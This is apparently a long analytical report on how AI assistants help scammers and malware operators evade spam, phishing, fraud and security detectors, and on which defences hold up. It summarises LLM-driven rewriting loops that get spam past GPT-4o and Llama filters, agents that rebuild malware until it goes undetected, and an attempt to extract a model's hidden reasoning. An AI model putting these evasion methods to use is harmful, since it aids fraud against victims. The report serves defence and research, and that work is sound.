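A language model can judge a message by what the sender wants the reader to do, so rewording should matter less. But when Afane and colleagues gave the 400 advance-fee scams to five older models, the models did only somewhat better. Llama 3 missed 4 of the originals and 33 of the emails rewritten with examples, while Gemini 1.5 missed 14 originals and 89 of those rewrites.

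Toth and colleagues tested a much newer model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, alongside Qwen-2.5-72B, a model from 2024. They used a language model to produce six variants of each of 3,300 real emails, with different lengths and either real or invented company names. Qwen was less accurate on the variants than on the originals, while Gemini was equally accurate or up to two percentage points better. Some of that improvement could be because generating the variants also removed formatting errors from the old emails. But there was no sign that rewording alone made Gemini less accurate. When given only the subject and body, it labelled 33 phishing emails as valid, compared with 1,190 for Qwen.

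The researchers also gave both models the sender, links and attachment names. Gemini then labelled only 13 phishing emails as valid, and the number of valid emails it labelled as phishing fell from 398 to 215. This supports the idea that links and senders help, but the result is partly due to how the test data was made. Another Gemini model had invented many of the links, under rules that allowed only lookalike or made-up domains in phishing emails but allowed official domains in valid ones. Real attackers sometimes send phishing emails from a hacked account at a genuine company.

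Both models caught only 25–29% of ordinary spam, even without any attempt at evasion. They labelled most of the rest as valid, probably because whether an advert is spam depends on who receives it. A provider knows whether a user opens a shop's newsletters, but the models can't learn that from the text.

None of the variants in this dataset were meant to evade a filter. An attacker who wants to evade one can use its answers to guide the rewriting. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a fully closed loop against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. In the main attack, one language model suggests why the filter caught a message, a second turns that explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the message and a fourth checks whether the meaning has survived. If the filter still catches the message, the process repeats, up to eight times. In a simpler version,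 a single model does the rewriting, and the only feedback it gets is whether it succeeded.

Between 25% and 75% of the spam tested got through, depending on the filter, the set of messages and the version of the attack. An older method that made typos, swapped synonyms and paraphrased without guidance managed 0–1%. This suggests that to get past language models, rewriting needed to address the reason a message was flagged. But many attacks succeeded in the earliest rounds, so the eight rounds of feedback helped less than one might expect. On GPT-4o, the main attack cost 7 cents per message and the simpler one 1.5 cents. Both are expensive compared with 0.17 cents, but the cost is trivial if the spammer sends the result to thousands of people.

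The attacker doesn't necessarily need access to the target either. Sultana and colleagues took messages that GPT-4o or Llama had misclassified and tried them on a classifier that hadn't been used in the attack. Between 82% and 99% of the spam got past it, compared with about 10% of unmodified spam. A spammer could therefore test messages on a rented model and send only the ones that got past it.

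They also tested three defences, none of which worked well on spam:

- Flagging text that a language model finds statistically improbable missed 77–100% of the successful attacks when set to flag 1% of honest messages. The rewritten spam was simply ordinary prose.
- Asking a language model whether someone had manipulated the message missed 92–100%.
- Paraphrasing each message before judging it corrected the verdict on 14–40%.

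Models newer than GPT-4o can still be fooled. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 could detect phishing with over 90% accuracy, but that attackers could exploit them with reworded text, other languages or instructions to the model placed in the email. Gemini-3.1-Pro's steady performance on reworded mail is encouraging, but none of these studies ran the adaptive attack against a model that recent, and the attacker would have a better model too.

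### Does the rewritten text still fool people?

A message that gets past a filter is useless to a scammer if the rewriting has removed what made it work. Most of the researchers checked for this with similarity scores, which measure whether two texts mean roughly the same thing. Josten and Weis report an average of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. These scores are a reasonable check for gibberish, but they don't measure whether anyone would click.

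The examples are more informative. In one Korean call, the original scammer talks about a fraud case involving the victim's bank accounts. In GPT-4o's version, the caller is curious about how people use their accounts, mentions a friend's trouble and offers to exchange opinions. Li and colleagues present this as preserving the core message, but the rewritten call seems very unlikely to persuade anyone to hand over their bank details.

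Sultana and colleagues report similar losses. Their rewritten spam often had a placeholder in place of the link, phone number or email address. They point out that a spammer could put the details back by hand, but the filter would then receive a different message, which they don't report testing. Llama's rewrites were often just short fragments of the original that still received high similarity scores. The highest success rate on spam, 75%, came from a version of the attack with this fault.

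Afane and colleagues told GPT-4o to avoid urgency and leave out sums of money. They argue that a calmer email seems more trustworthy, which is plausible for phishing that imitates a routine account notice. It is much less plausible for an advance-fee scam, where a large sum of money is the bait. Graham's old argument that toned-down spam would sell less may therefore still hold for some scams, but not for fake account notices.

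Models can write phishing emails that work. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 101 participants each received one of four kinds of email. The click rate was 12% for generic phishing, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with. In an earlier test with 112 people, described in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), the rate was 30–44% for GPT-4's emails and 69–79% for the best human-designed ones. The groups were small and the two tests differed, but automated phishing no longer seems clearly worse than an expert's.

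Those emails were written to persuade their recipients, while the rewritten emails were meant to get past filters. None of the rewriting experiments covered here tested the same text for both persuasiveness and filter evasion. If a fifth of rewritten emails pass a filter that used to stop nearly all of them, but half as many readers fall for each one, the scammer still deceives many more people than before. If hardly anyone falls for them, the filter's failure does very little harm.

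Getting convincing text also meant discarding bad output, at least with older models. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports that only 88 of about 300 phishing emails generated with models including ChatGPT and Llama were realistic enough to use. It attributes many of the failures to the models' safety training. A scammer using a weaker model, or one with stricter safeguards, would have to do the same sorting or send the bad emails along with the good.

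### Does retraining restore detection?

Retraining on rewritten mail worked well in the one experiment that measured it directly. Afane and colleagues retrained their three simple classifiers after adding phishing emails that GPT-4 or Llama 3 had rewritten, and accuracy on rewritten phishing rose by 10 to 13 percentage points. The support vector machine reached 94.4%, slightly above the 92.5% of original phishing emails it had caught before retraining. *Analysis and prevention of AI-based phishing email attacks* (2024) also found that classifiers could recognise AI-written phishing with high accuracy, provided they had trained on it.

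But the test emails in the retraining experiment were all phishing, so a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The result doesn't show how many legitimate emails the retrained filters would block. According to the 2024 analysis, even accurate classifiers might delete too much legitimate mail if they acted automatically.

If most of the AI-written emails in the training data are phishing, a filter can do well by learning to recognise AI-written prose. It would then also flag legitimate emails from the many people who write with an AI assistant. In the data for *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism*, 41,333 of the 47,575 model-written emails (87%) were phishing. The remedy is to include plenty of legitimate AI-written emails in training and to report the false positive rate on them separately.

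Filters based on writing style may also be vulnerable to AI rewriting. Opara and colleagues' best classifier reached 96% accuracy, though only on a very small set of emails, using features such as the number of commands, the density of clauses and the use of first-person pronouns. But an attacker can ask an assistant to use fewer commands and shorter sentences as easily as to replace suspicious words.

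Like Lowd and Meek in 2005, Afane and colleagues didn't let the attacker respond to the retrained filters. An attacker could probably respond faster now. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed thousands of test messages to find useful words, whereas Sultana and colleagues' attack needed at most eight rounds per message.

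## What have attackers been caught doing with assistants?

Known attackers have mostly used assistants to write, translate and program faster, and only a few cases involve adapting to a detector. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, which investigate accounts that break their rules and publish some of what they find. Their cases cover all four degrees of help described in the first section. The clearest example of a closed loop comes from an espionage group hiding malware. None of the cases below involves an assistant adjusting payments until they got past a bank's detector.

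### Advice on getting past a platform's checks

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an investment scam, very likely run from Nigeria, whose operators asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy people in Latin America with social media ads. They also asked how to hide their location and avoid the platforms' restrictions, and had ChatGPT check their draft ads against one platform's public terms of service. An honest advertiser might ask for the same check, so OpenAI can only tell from context that such a request is abuse. The scammers may have learned little about the platform's detector, because terms of service list what a platform forbids but don't explain how its software scores ads.

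Influence operations, which use fake accounts to spread political messages, face many of the same detectors as scammers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. In some prompts, the operators asked for content that would meet the guidelines of Meta, which owns Facebook.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that a group in China had studied Facebook much more thoroughly. The group, probably a company team working for provincial governments, used ChatGPT to write and edit internal work reports about how to keep accounts credible and anticipate the platforms' enforcement. Much of the analysis seems to have been the operators' own, so the case is better evidence that attackers study detectors than that ChatGPT taught them how to beat one.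 Most of the posts that OpenAI traced to the group got little or no response.

### Rewriting messages and apps

Writing and translation are the most common uses in the published scam cases. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that every scam network the company had banned that year used AI mainly to work faster or at larger scale. The networks used it to translate messages, write to victims and produce posts for fake investment firms. One scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory beds.

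Some scammers asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its writing, because people online had begun to treat them as a sign of AI. Like misspelling "Viagra", this changes a surface feature and takes almost no effort. The scammers may have wanted to fool suspicious readers as much as software. OpenAI also found an article on a Ghanaian news site in which somebody had garbled a sentence by deleting the dashes.

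After WhatsApp banned a Cambodian scam network's fake investment groups, the network used ChatGPT to limit the damage. The scammers wrote to their targets, claiming that a competitor had falsely reported the groups. The messages could help the network keep victims it had already recruited, but they didn't help it get past WhatsApp's detector.

Posts from a Russian influence operation show that the account sending a post can matter much more than the text. The operator used ChatGPT to generate seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI's explanation that the followers made the difference is very plausible because all six posts came from the same model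 and prompt, although six posts aren't an experiment.

The largest fraud case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) combined AI-written conversation with apps built to get past automated checks. The operator, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001, was an app studio in China that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Users paid to keep chatting. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Each persona averaged about 36 messages a day, a rate one person could keep up for a single persona but not for thousands.

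The studio designed its apps to pass review by Apple's and Google's app stores and made them different enough that the stores' similarity checks wouldn't link them. This is like rewording every copy of a spam message. The apps reached many users, but Anthropic doesn't report how many the stores rejected or removed, so it is unknown how often the disguise worked.

About a quarter of the profiles users saw belonged to real gig workers, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users back on social media to convince them that the app was genuine. Claude could supply any amount of conversation, but it couldn't appear on video or provide a social media account with a history. The studio also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot, so it had feedback from its victims as well as from the app stores.

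### Tools for fraud, and the data it needs

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Spanish-speaking criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to maintain and improve an invitation-only shop for stolen credit cards. The shop tested cards through three checking services before selling them. Claude helped the operator keep the tests running when one service failed and pace them to avoid detection. This is the closest case in the report to adapting to a payment detector. But the tests were meant to find out which cards still worked, and Anthropic doesn't describe any software that learned what kind of purchase a bank would approve.

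The same report describes a synthetic identity service, which sells made-up identities that a bank or platform may accept as real customers. Anthropic says the service's operator launched it successfully and used Claude for several parts of it. The rest of the entry repeats the card shop's description word for word, including the card-checking services, so the repetition is probably an editing mistake. The one-line summary doesn't give enough detail to judge how much Claude helped or whether the identities passed any checks.

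In a later case, Anthropic found that GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group motivated by money, ran what the company calls a fraud account factory. The group had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. Bots signed up for accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, got through automated identity checks and stored the verified accounts for later use. The group bought CAPTCHA solutions from commercial services, as spammers were already doing in 2010. It also tricked people into completing genuine identity checks and then took over the verified sessions. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts the group created or which parts of the process Claude ran.

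Assistants can also help criminals steal data that the assistants can't generate. As discussed in an earlier section, an assistant can seldom supply access, such as stolen cards or payment records, to a thief who only asks for advice. But Anthropic also describes data thieves, apparently affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who had AI agents do much of the work of breaking into companies. One breach took a few hours from first entry to bulk theft. Another yielded millions of payment card records, and one affiliate was building a shop for stolen cards. If agents make such thefts more common, stolen cards could become cheaper and more criminals could get the data needed to train a stand-in for a bank's detector. The case includes no evidence that anyone has yet used the data this way.

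Another criminal in Anthropic's 2025 cases used Claude to sort data stolen from infected computers into profiles of the victims' online habits. Knowing a victim's habits helped make the simulated thefts in Milan so effective. But these profiles covered which websites people visited, and Anthropic describes them as a way to choose victims, not to imitate the victims' payments.

### Malware that agents rebuilt until it passed

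The clearest published case of attackers using AI to repeatedly test and revise their work against detectors involves malware, not fraud. Anthropic calls the group responsible GTG-20006 and links it to Russian state espionage. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, when one did, changed and rebuilt it. They were designed to repeat this until the malware evaded detection. The group then used the malware in live operations. Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, including government ministries, embassies and defence companies.

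Anthropic doesn't report how long a rebuild took or how long each new version stayed undetected. The timing model from an earlier section depends on those two quantities, so the case shows that the loop exists but not how much it changed the balance between attackers and detectors.

Malware suits closed-loop testing because an attacker can install a security product on a private computer, test against it, and get results immediately at almost no cost. Spammers can do the same with a free filter, but card thieves can't do it with a bank's detector.

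Earlier cases had a looser version of the loop. In 2025 an extortionist used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, and when the first attempts to hide a program failed, Claude suggested other ways to hide it. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) lists "quicker adjustments when something failed" among the likely benefits to a Chinese-language phishing group. OpenAI found no new offensive capability in that case, and the group still left implausible contact details in its emails.

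OpenAI files some of this activity under "LLM-Enhanced Anomaly Detection Evasion". In the October 2025 cases, that category covers Russian-speaking criminals who disguised malware from security software, and the phishing group's attempts to make its malware's network traffic less conspicuous. Neither involved a fraud detector, although the category's name could suggest bank fraud.

AI companies have also seen attackers probe the companies' own defences. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, an AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a much larger campaign. As with Lowd and Meek's spammer, the size of the campaign justified many tests. Anthropic doesn't say whether an assistant wrote the requests.

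In another campaign, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the operators had a second pool of fake accounts ready when Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts in the first, so they could carry on quickly. Under the timing model, a detector benefits least when attackers have prepared in advance like this.

### How much spam AI writes

Case studies can't show how common AI use is. Researchers at Columbia University and the email security company Barracuda estimated in 2025 that AI had written about 51% of the spam in their data for that April. For business email compromise, in which a scammer poses as a manager or supplier to request a payment, the figure was 14%. The researchers used a classifier to tell AI writing from human writing. They checked its errors on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because people had almost certainly written those.

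The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes, but were no more urgent than the others. The researchers also saw signs that attackers were trying different wordings. This fits the second degree of help, rewriting, and suggests that spammers were improving old pitches more than inventing new ones.

The 51% figure doesn't show that AI helped spam reach anyone. It covers only emails that Barracuda had detected, so the share among emails that got through could be higher or lower. The classifier can also miss edited AI text. And a spammer may use AI because it is cheaper than a translator, not to evade the filter.

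### What fraud losses can show

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center gave AI its own section for the first time in its report on 2025. The table combines figures from SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) and HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, and the averages are calculated from those figures.

| | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
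| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion | $20,700 |
| Cyber-enabled fraud | about 453,000 | over $17.7 billion | about $39,000 |
| Complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | $893 million | about $39,900 |

Complaints that mention AI made up 2% of the total and 4% of the losses. Their average loss was almost twice that of all complaints, but about the same as that of cyber-enabled fraud. The higher average is more likely to come from people mentioning AI mostly when they report expensive kinds of fraud than from AI making scams more lucrative. Investment scams alone accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

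The FBI warned that its AI figures may be too low. A victim may recognise a fake video of a celebrity but has little chance of knowing that a model translated the scammer's messages or wrote the code for a website. Other victims may wrongly blame AI. Because 2025 was the first year with a separate section on AI, the figures don't yet show a trend.

Total losses are even harder to interpret. Complaints to the FBI rose by 17% from 2024 to 2025, but a rise can reflect more reporting, more online payments or more scammers, as well as better tools. Trends also differ between places where criminals have the same assistants. UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, put losses at about £1.17 billion in both 2023 and 2024, while the payment fraud that the European Banking Authority counts rose by a fifth. Many victims of investment scams send the money themselves, so a large loss doesn't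 necessarily mean that an attacker adapted a payment to get past a detector.

### Old playbooks or a new cost for defenders?

OpenAI and Anthropic have drawn different conclusions from their cases. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and don't gain novel offensive capability. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote of GTG-20006 that AI had "inverted the cost back onto defenders". A new detection used to force attackers to spend time rebuilding their tools, but Anthropic argued that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders can produce them.

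The two claims are more compatible than they sound. Anthropic also says that the attacks in its report were familiar and that none depended on an entirely new technique, and OpenAI also says that attackers move faster. An attacker who replaces a blocked variant sooner spends more time undetected, even if the tactic is old and the model taught the attacker nothing new.

Some of the difference may come from timing. Anthropic's cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, when models were much better at long programming tasks than those in OpenAI's October 2025 report. The kind of crime also matters. Anthropic's argument rests on malware, which agents can test in private, while OpenAI's scam cases mostly involve writing to people. In the published evidence, fraud still looks more like old methods with cheaper labour. The dating apps are a partial exception, because their makers designed them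 to evade the app stores' checks.

Neither company has measured how much an assistant helps attackers by comparing those who have one with those who don't. Anthropic's informed judgement is that small groups ran campaigns that would previously have needed many skilled people. However, GTG-20006 was a capable espionage group that might have rebuilt its malware without an assistant.

The forum research by Hughes and colleagues suggests less dramatic change among ordinary criminals. They cite an earlier study of 160 forum threads in which people mostly tried to use mainstream assistants or get around their safeguards. Very few succeeded with "Dark AI", models sold specifically for crime, and Hughes and colleagues found much the same. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. But both accounts can be accurate about the people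 they cover, because beginners who fail complain on forums, while a lone attacker who succeeds is more likely to appear in a company's threat report.

### What the published cases leave out

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel ones it has found and "aren't typical misuse", so counting them would exaggerate how sophisticated the average attacker is. Both companies are also describing abuse of their own products, so they have an interest in how serious it looks and how well they appear to handle it.

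Other gaps make the problem look smaller. A company can't see what people do with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against a Japanese politician. ChatGPT refused, but a few weeks later the user returned for help editing a report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports mentioned locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. If the user hadn't come back, OpenAI would have known only about the refused request.

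Attackers can hide their activity by using stolen access keys. In one of Anthropic's cases, an activist hacker ran a month-long campaign on other people's keys, mixing the traffic with that of the keys' real owners. Attackers can also split a project into harmless-looking requests or spread it over several companies' models, so that no company sees the whole.

Even when a company sees the requests, it often can't see the result. OpenAI estimated from scammers' own messages that one Cambodian romance scam was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but it couldn't verify the figures. The Chinese user was unusually frank about failure, reporting that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. In a wider effort of more than 50,000 posts, fewer than 150 had received over 300 shares or comments.

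Banks and platforms hold the missing evidence because they can see which attempts passed and how soon a blocked attacker returned with something different. Guerra and colleagues measured this for spam by running years of messages through successive releases of one filter. A bank could do the same with its old detectors and confirmed frauds from before and after 2022. Finding that new rules now lose their effectiveness in days instead of months would be much better evidence of faster adaptation than another striking case, although the bank would still have to rule out other causes.

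## Which changes to the model make a detector harder to evade?

The most dependable changes make a detector rely on features that attackers cannot easily change, or can change only in ways that make them look more suspicious. Most other changes slow attackers down without stopping them. Published success rates are a poor guide to which changes are dependable, because the people who propose a defence usually also choose the attack they test it on.

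### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they examined. The defences came from three leading machine-learning conferences, and nearly all were for image classifiers. By then, nearly every new defence had been tested against an adaptive attack, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But many developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence instead of designing one to target their own defence.

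One of the thirteen defences made the classifier's output jump abruptly after tiny changes to an image, so attackers couldn't follow the gradient to find changes that would fool it. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the general direction in which to change the image by testing 20,000 small changes, and accuracy under attack fell from 50% to 0.16%. The developers had also trained the classifier on attacked images, which gave some protection on its own, so it would have done better without the defence.

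A test against a fixed attack shows only that the defence stops that attack. Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters and Afane and colleagues' retrained phishing classifiers both did well in such tests. In the image experiments, the attacker had full knowledge of each model and could alter any pixel, so a bank's defences might not collapse as completely as the image defences did.

By 2025, the best ensemble of AI agents in AutoAdvExBench broke 37% of the real-code defences without an expert directing each attack, although Tramèr and colleagues had reasonably thought in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Automation makes a defence less safe if it has survived because nobody took the trouble to design an attack for it.

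### Training on simulated attacks

In *adversarial training*, the defender adds disguised malicious events to the training data with their correct label. The usual version solves:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in P(x)} J(\theta, x', y) \right]$$

In the inner part, the attacker picks the disguise $x'$ that most increases the model's error $J$ from the set $P(x)$ of disguises available for event $x$. In the outer part, the defender picks the weights $\theta$ that keep this worst-case error as small as possible. If the simulated attacker is weak or has the wrong set of disguises, the model learns to resist the wrong disguises.

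Paladini and colleagues designed a version for banks. They took real, legitimate transfers and kept the amount and time, which their attacker would imitate, but changed details the attacker would find hard to imitate, such as the recipient's account and the internet connection. In one example, a customer's transfer of €3,100 to an Italian account became a transfer of the same amount, at the same second, to a Spanish account through a different internet provider. If the bank's current model passed the altered transfer, they labeled it as fraud, added it to the training data and retrained the model.

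The table shows how much the simulated thief then stole from 30 victims with the greediest strategy, and the change from the undefended detector.

| Bank's detector | Black-box attacker | White-box attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest with an anomaly detector | €54,517 (−13%) | €210,141 (−25%) |
| Random forest | €4,330 (−93%) | €126,509 (−64%) |
| Logistic regression | €36,243 (−85%) | €360,892 (−59%) |
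| XGBoost | €0 (−100%) | €146,059 (−69%) |
| Neural network | €151,071 (−45%) | €374,888 (−23%) |
| Support vector machine | €30,637 (−91%) | €161,967 (−84%) |

Before this training, losses to the black-box attacker were four times as high with XGBoost as with the random forest. After it, XGBoost had no losses to that attacker. The weakest result was for the random forest with an anomaly detector, where an attacker using one of the other strategies stole 32% more than before.

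False positives rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. If a detector already flagged 5% of 999,000 legitimate payments, an 83% rise would add about 41,000 false alerts. This probably happened because an honest customer's payment to someone new from a new device looks much like the artificial frauds. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that retraining on disguised examples also drastically raised false positives in earlier malware research. The paper kept its own false positives low by training only against small changes.

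The Milan test was only partly adaptive. The white-box attacker had an exact copy of the retrained model and never triggered an alert, but it kept searching in the same way, mainly by lowering the amount. An obvious alternative would be to send the transfer through the victim's own device, so that the connection matches too. Paladini and colleagues also used frauds from the same attack to choose how many artificial frauds to add, which favours the defence. They left tests against adaptive attacks to future work.

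Their comparison with adversarial training from image recognition is more conclusive. They trained the neural network against the fast gradient sign method, which changes every feature by the same amount. Averaged over the three strategies, the black-box attacker then stole 13% more than with no defence, whereas training on artificial frauds reduced the amount stolen by 57%. The altered examples used in training have to resemble what a thief can do. *Adversarial Robustness with Nonuniform Perturbations* applies the same principle to malware, credit risk and spam. Its training method lets some features change more than others and accounts for how they depend on each other.

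### Amazon's ProFraudGuard

Instead of writing rules for artificial frauds, a defender can have a language model search for them. Singh, Kumar and Nagarajan (2026), in *ProFraudGuard*, describe a system they developed at Amazon to catch fraudulent business accounts at sign-up, when the detector has little more than a business name and an email address. A language model invents registrations and earns a reward for each one. The main part of the reward is:

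$$R_d = -\log D(x)$$

Here $D(x)$ is the detector's risk score, between 0 and 1. The language model gets a reward of about 0.1 for a registration that scores 0.9 and 2.3 for one that scores 0.1. Other terms reward new, correctly formatted registrations and penalise copies of legitimate ones. The detector then trains on the results, the language model adapts to the updated detector, and the cycle repeats six times.

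Singh and colleagues present this as inverse reinforcement learning, which normally means inferring someone's aims from their behaviour. But here the designers chose the attacker's main aim, a low risk score. The language model learns ways to achieve it, and the reward does not measure how real fraudsters respond to being blocked.

The detector's area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.47 to 0.59 on about 18,000 later registrations that investigators had labelled. Training instead with about 50,000 examples from a language model that got no feedback from the detector lowered it to 0.38, partly because those examples were repetitive and often badly formatted. A bank that simply asks an assistant for a batch of fake frauds and trains its detector on them could make the detector worse.

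ProFraudGuard found 21.51% more fraud than earlier systems had caught, but it had already found 18.46% more before adversarial training, which added only 3.05 percentage points. The improved detector was also trained on three months of newer registrations, and no comparison separates their effect from that of the adversarial training. Singh and colleagues don't report an attack by anyone outside the training loop, so there is evidence that ProFraudGuard catches more ordinary fraud, but not that it is hard to evade.

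### Scores that innocent additions cannot lower

The loan advert in the first section got past a linear filter when the spammer added "meeting" and "attached", because both words had negative weights. A *monotonic* classifier rules this out. Its score $s$ satisfies:

$$x_i \le x'_i \ \text{for every feature } i \quad \Rightarrow \quad s(x) \le s(x')$$

If each feature in a linear filter is 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is absent, the defender can forbid negative weights so that adding words never lowers the score. The table uses the earlier weights ("loan" 1.5, "guaranteed" 2.0, "click" 1.0, "meeting" −0.9, "attached" −0.8) and a threshold of 3.0, then sets the two negative weights to zero.

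| Email | Original weights | No negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Advert: loan, guaranteed, click | 4.5, blocked | 4.5, blocked |
| Advert with "meeting" and "attached" added | 2.8, passed | 4.5, blocked |
| Honest email: loan, guaranteed, meeting, attached | 1.8, passed | 3.5, blocked |
| Advert reworded without "guaranteed" | 2.5, passed | 2.5, passed |

The honest email is now a false positive, because its office vocabulary no longer lowers its score. Raising the threshold to 3.6 would let it through, but would also let through an advert containing only "loan" and "guaranteed". Rewording a message can still evade the filter, because it removes suspicious words instead of adding innocent ones. Monotonic filters are therefore a weak defence against an assistant that can rewrite the whole message, although they would have been a strong one against Lowd and Meek's good-word attack.

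Adding clean features to an attack doesn't help it evade a monotonic model, so the attacker would have to remove malicious ones, as Microsoft explains. These models suit malware better than some other threats, since a malicious program often can't drop a suspicious feature and still do its job. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) examined in which direction an attacker could easily change each of 13 categories of features. They dropped features that could easily be changed in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. They kept digital signatures from trusted companies, because an attacker can strip a signature but can hardly obtain one, and treated a missing signature as suspicious.

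Incer and colleagues' monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary detector. They call the difference the "cost of security", though it comes from dropping features as well as from the monotonic constraint. They recovered most of it by flagging a program if either detector did, which caught 73% at the same false positive rate. That 73% includes 56% of the test malware that could not escape through any of the changes the researchers considered easy. The ordinary detector caught the other 17% only as long as nobody tried to evade it.

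*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) tested the effect of forbidding negative weights in a malware detector, using 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. Simulated attackers added up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious one. A standard linear detector missed every malicious app it had previously caught once a white-box attacker had altered them. When the detector could not use negative weights, the attacker got none past it. The restriction also lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alerts that are correct, from 30.5% to 23.6%.

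Part of that cost comes from adding evidence up. Herzog and colleagues built a detector, MalSets, that keeps only the strongest signal of each kind. If $r_j(S)$ is the strongest signal of kind $j$ among an app's features $S$, then adding features $o$ gives:

$$r_j(S \cup o) = \max\left(r_j(S),\, r_j(o)\right) \ge r_j(S)$$

The final score combines these signals with non-negative weights, so it can't fall either. MalSets reached an F1 of 38.4%, higher than ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison, and no attack evaded it. The same design without the constraint reached 48.1%, so the constraint lowered F1 by 9.7 percentage points. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) tried to reduce this loss by loosening the constraint, which also weakens the guarantee.

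*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that every robust classifier is equivalent to a monotonic one after suitable processing of its features. In payments, it is hard to find features that a thief can move in only one direction. A thief can't undo the cardholder's recent purchases, but can wait until they no longer count. If the fraud score could only rise with the payment amount, a thief would have to steal less to lower it, but the bank could no longer treat tiny payments as a warning sign, even though thieves use them to test cards. The monotonic detectors above have been tried on malware, not on payments.

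### Trees trained against the cost of each change

Attackers can raise or lower many useful features, but some changes are much harder to make than others. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, give the example that buying a new domain name costs a spammer less than renting a new server. In their method, the defender rates how hard each feature is to raise and to lower, and uses those ratings to train decision trees.

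Training builds a decision tree by choosing questions that separate malicious events from honest ones. Suppose there are 100 spam messages and 100 honest ones (invented numbers). A question about wording sorts 95 of each correctly, and a question about hosting sorts 85 of each. Ordinary training chooses the wording question. If every spammer can change the wording, that question catches no spam in the worst case and sorts only 95 of the 200 messages correctly. If only 10 of the spammers caught by the hosting question can afford new hosting, that question still sorts 160 correctly, so training that accounts for attackers' costs chooses it.

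Chen and colleagues trained 19 such models to detect malicious links on Twitter. The best one raised the total cost of evasion to 10.6 times that of an ordinary model. The test was demanding because the attacker had full access to the model and a method guaranteed to find the lowest-cost evasion. Models trained on the assumption that attackers could make larger changes were generally less accurate and produced more false positives, and they were not always more robust.

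The 10.6 is in units of assumed cost, and the same researchers chose the costs for both training and attack. If they underestimated the price of a server, evasion would cost spammers even more, but if they overestimated it, the protection would be weaker. AI assistants reduce the work of rewriting a message but not the price of a server or a stolen card, so some of these estimates go out of date faster than others. A defender using this method would need to revise the cost ratings for anything that mostly required skill or time.

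### Ensembles, randomness and secrecy

An ensemble combines several models so that if a disguise fools one, the others may still catch it. But disguises often carry over between models, as they did from the stand-ins to the banks' detectors in Milan. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke was an ensemble whose members each learned a different way of grouping the labels, with a majority vote to correct individual errors. Their attack cut its accuracy to 5%. Random forests, which are ensembles of trees, did well against outsiders in Milan, but in Herzog and colleagues' test, a white-box attacker was able to disguise all the malware the forests had caught so that it evaded them. In FraudBench, an ensemble looked strong under one set of rules and very weak under another.

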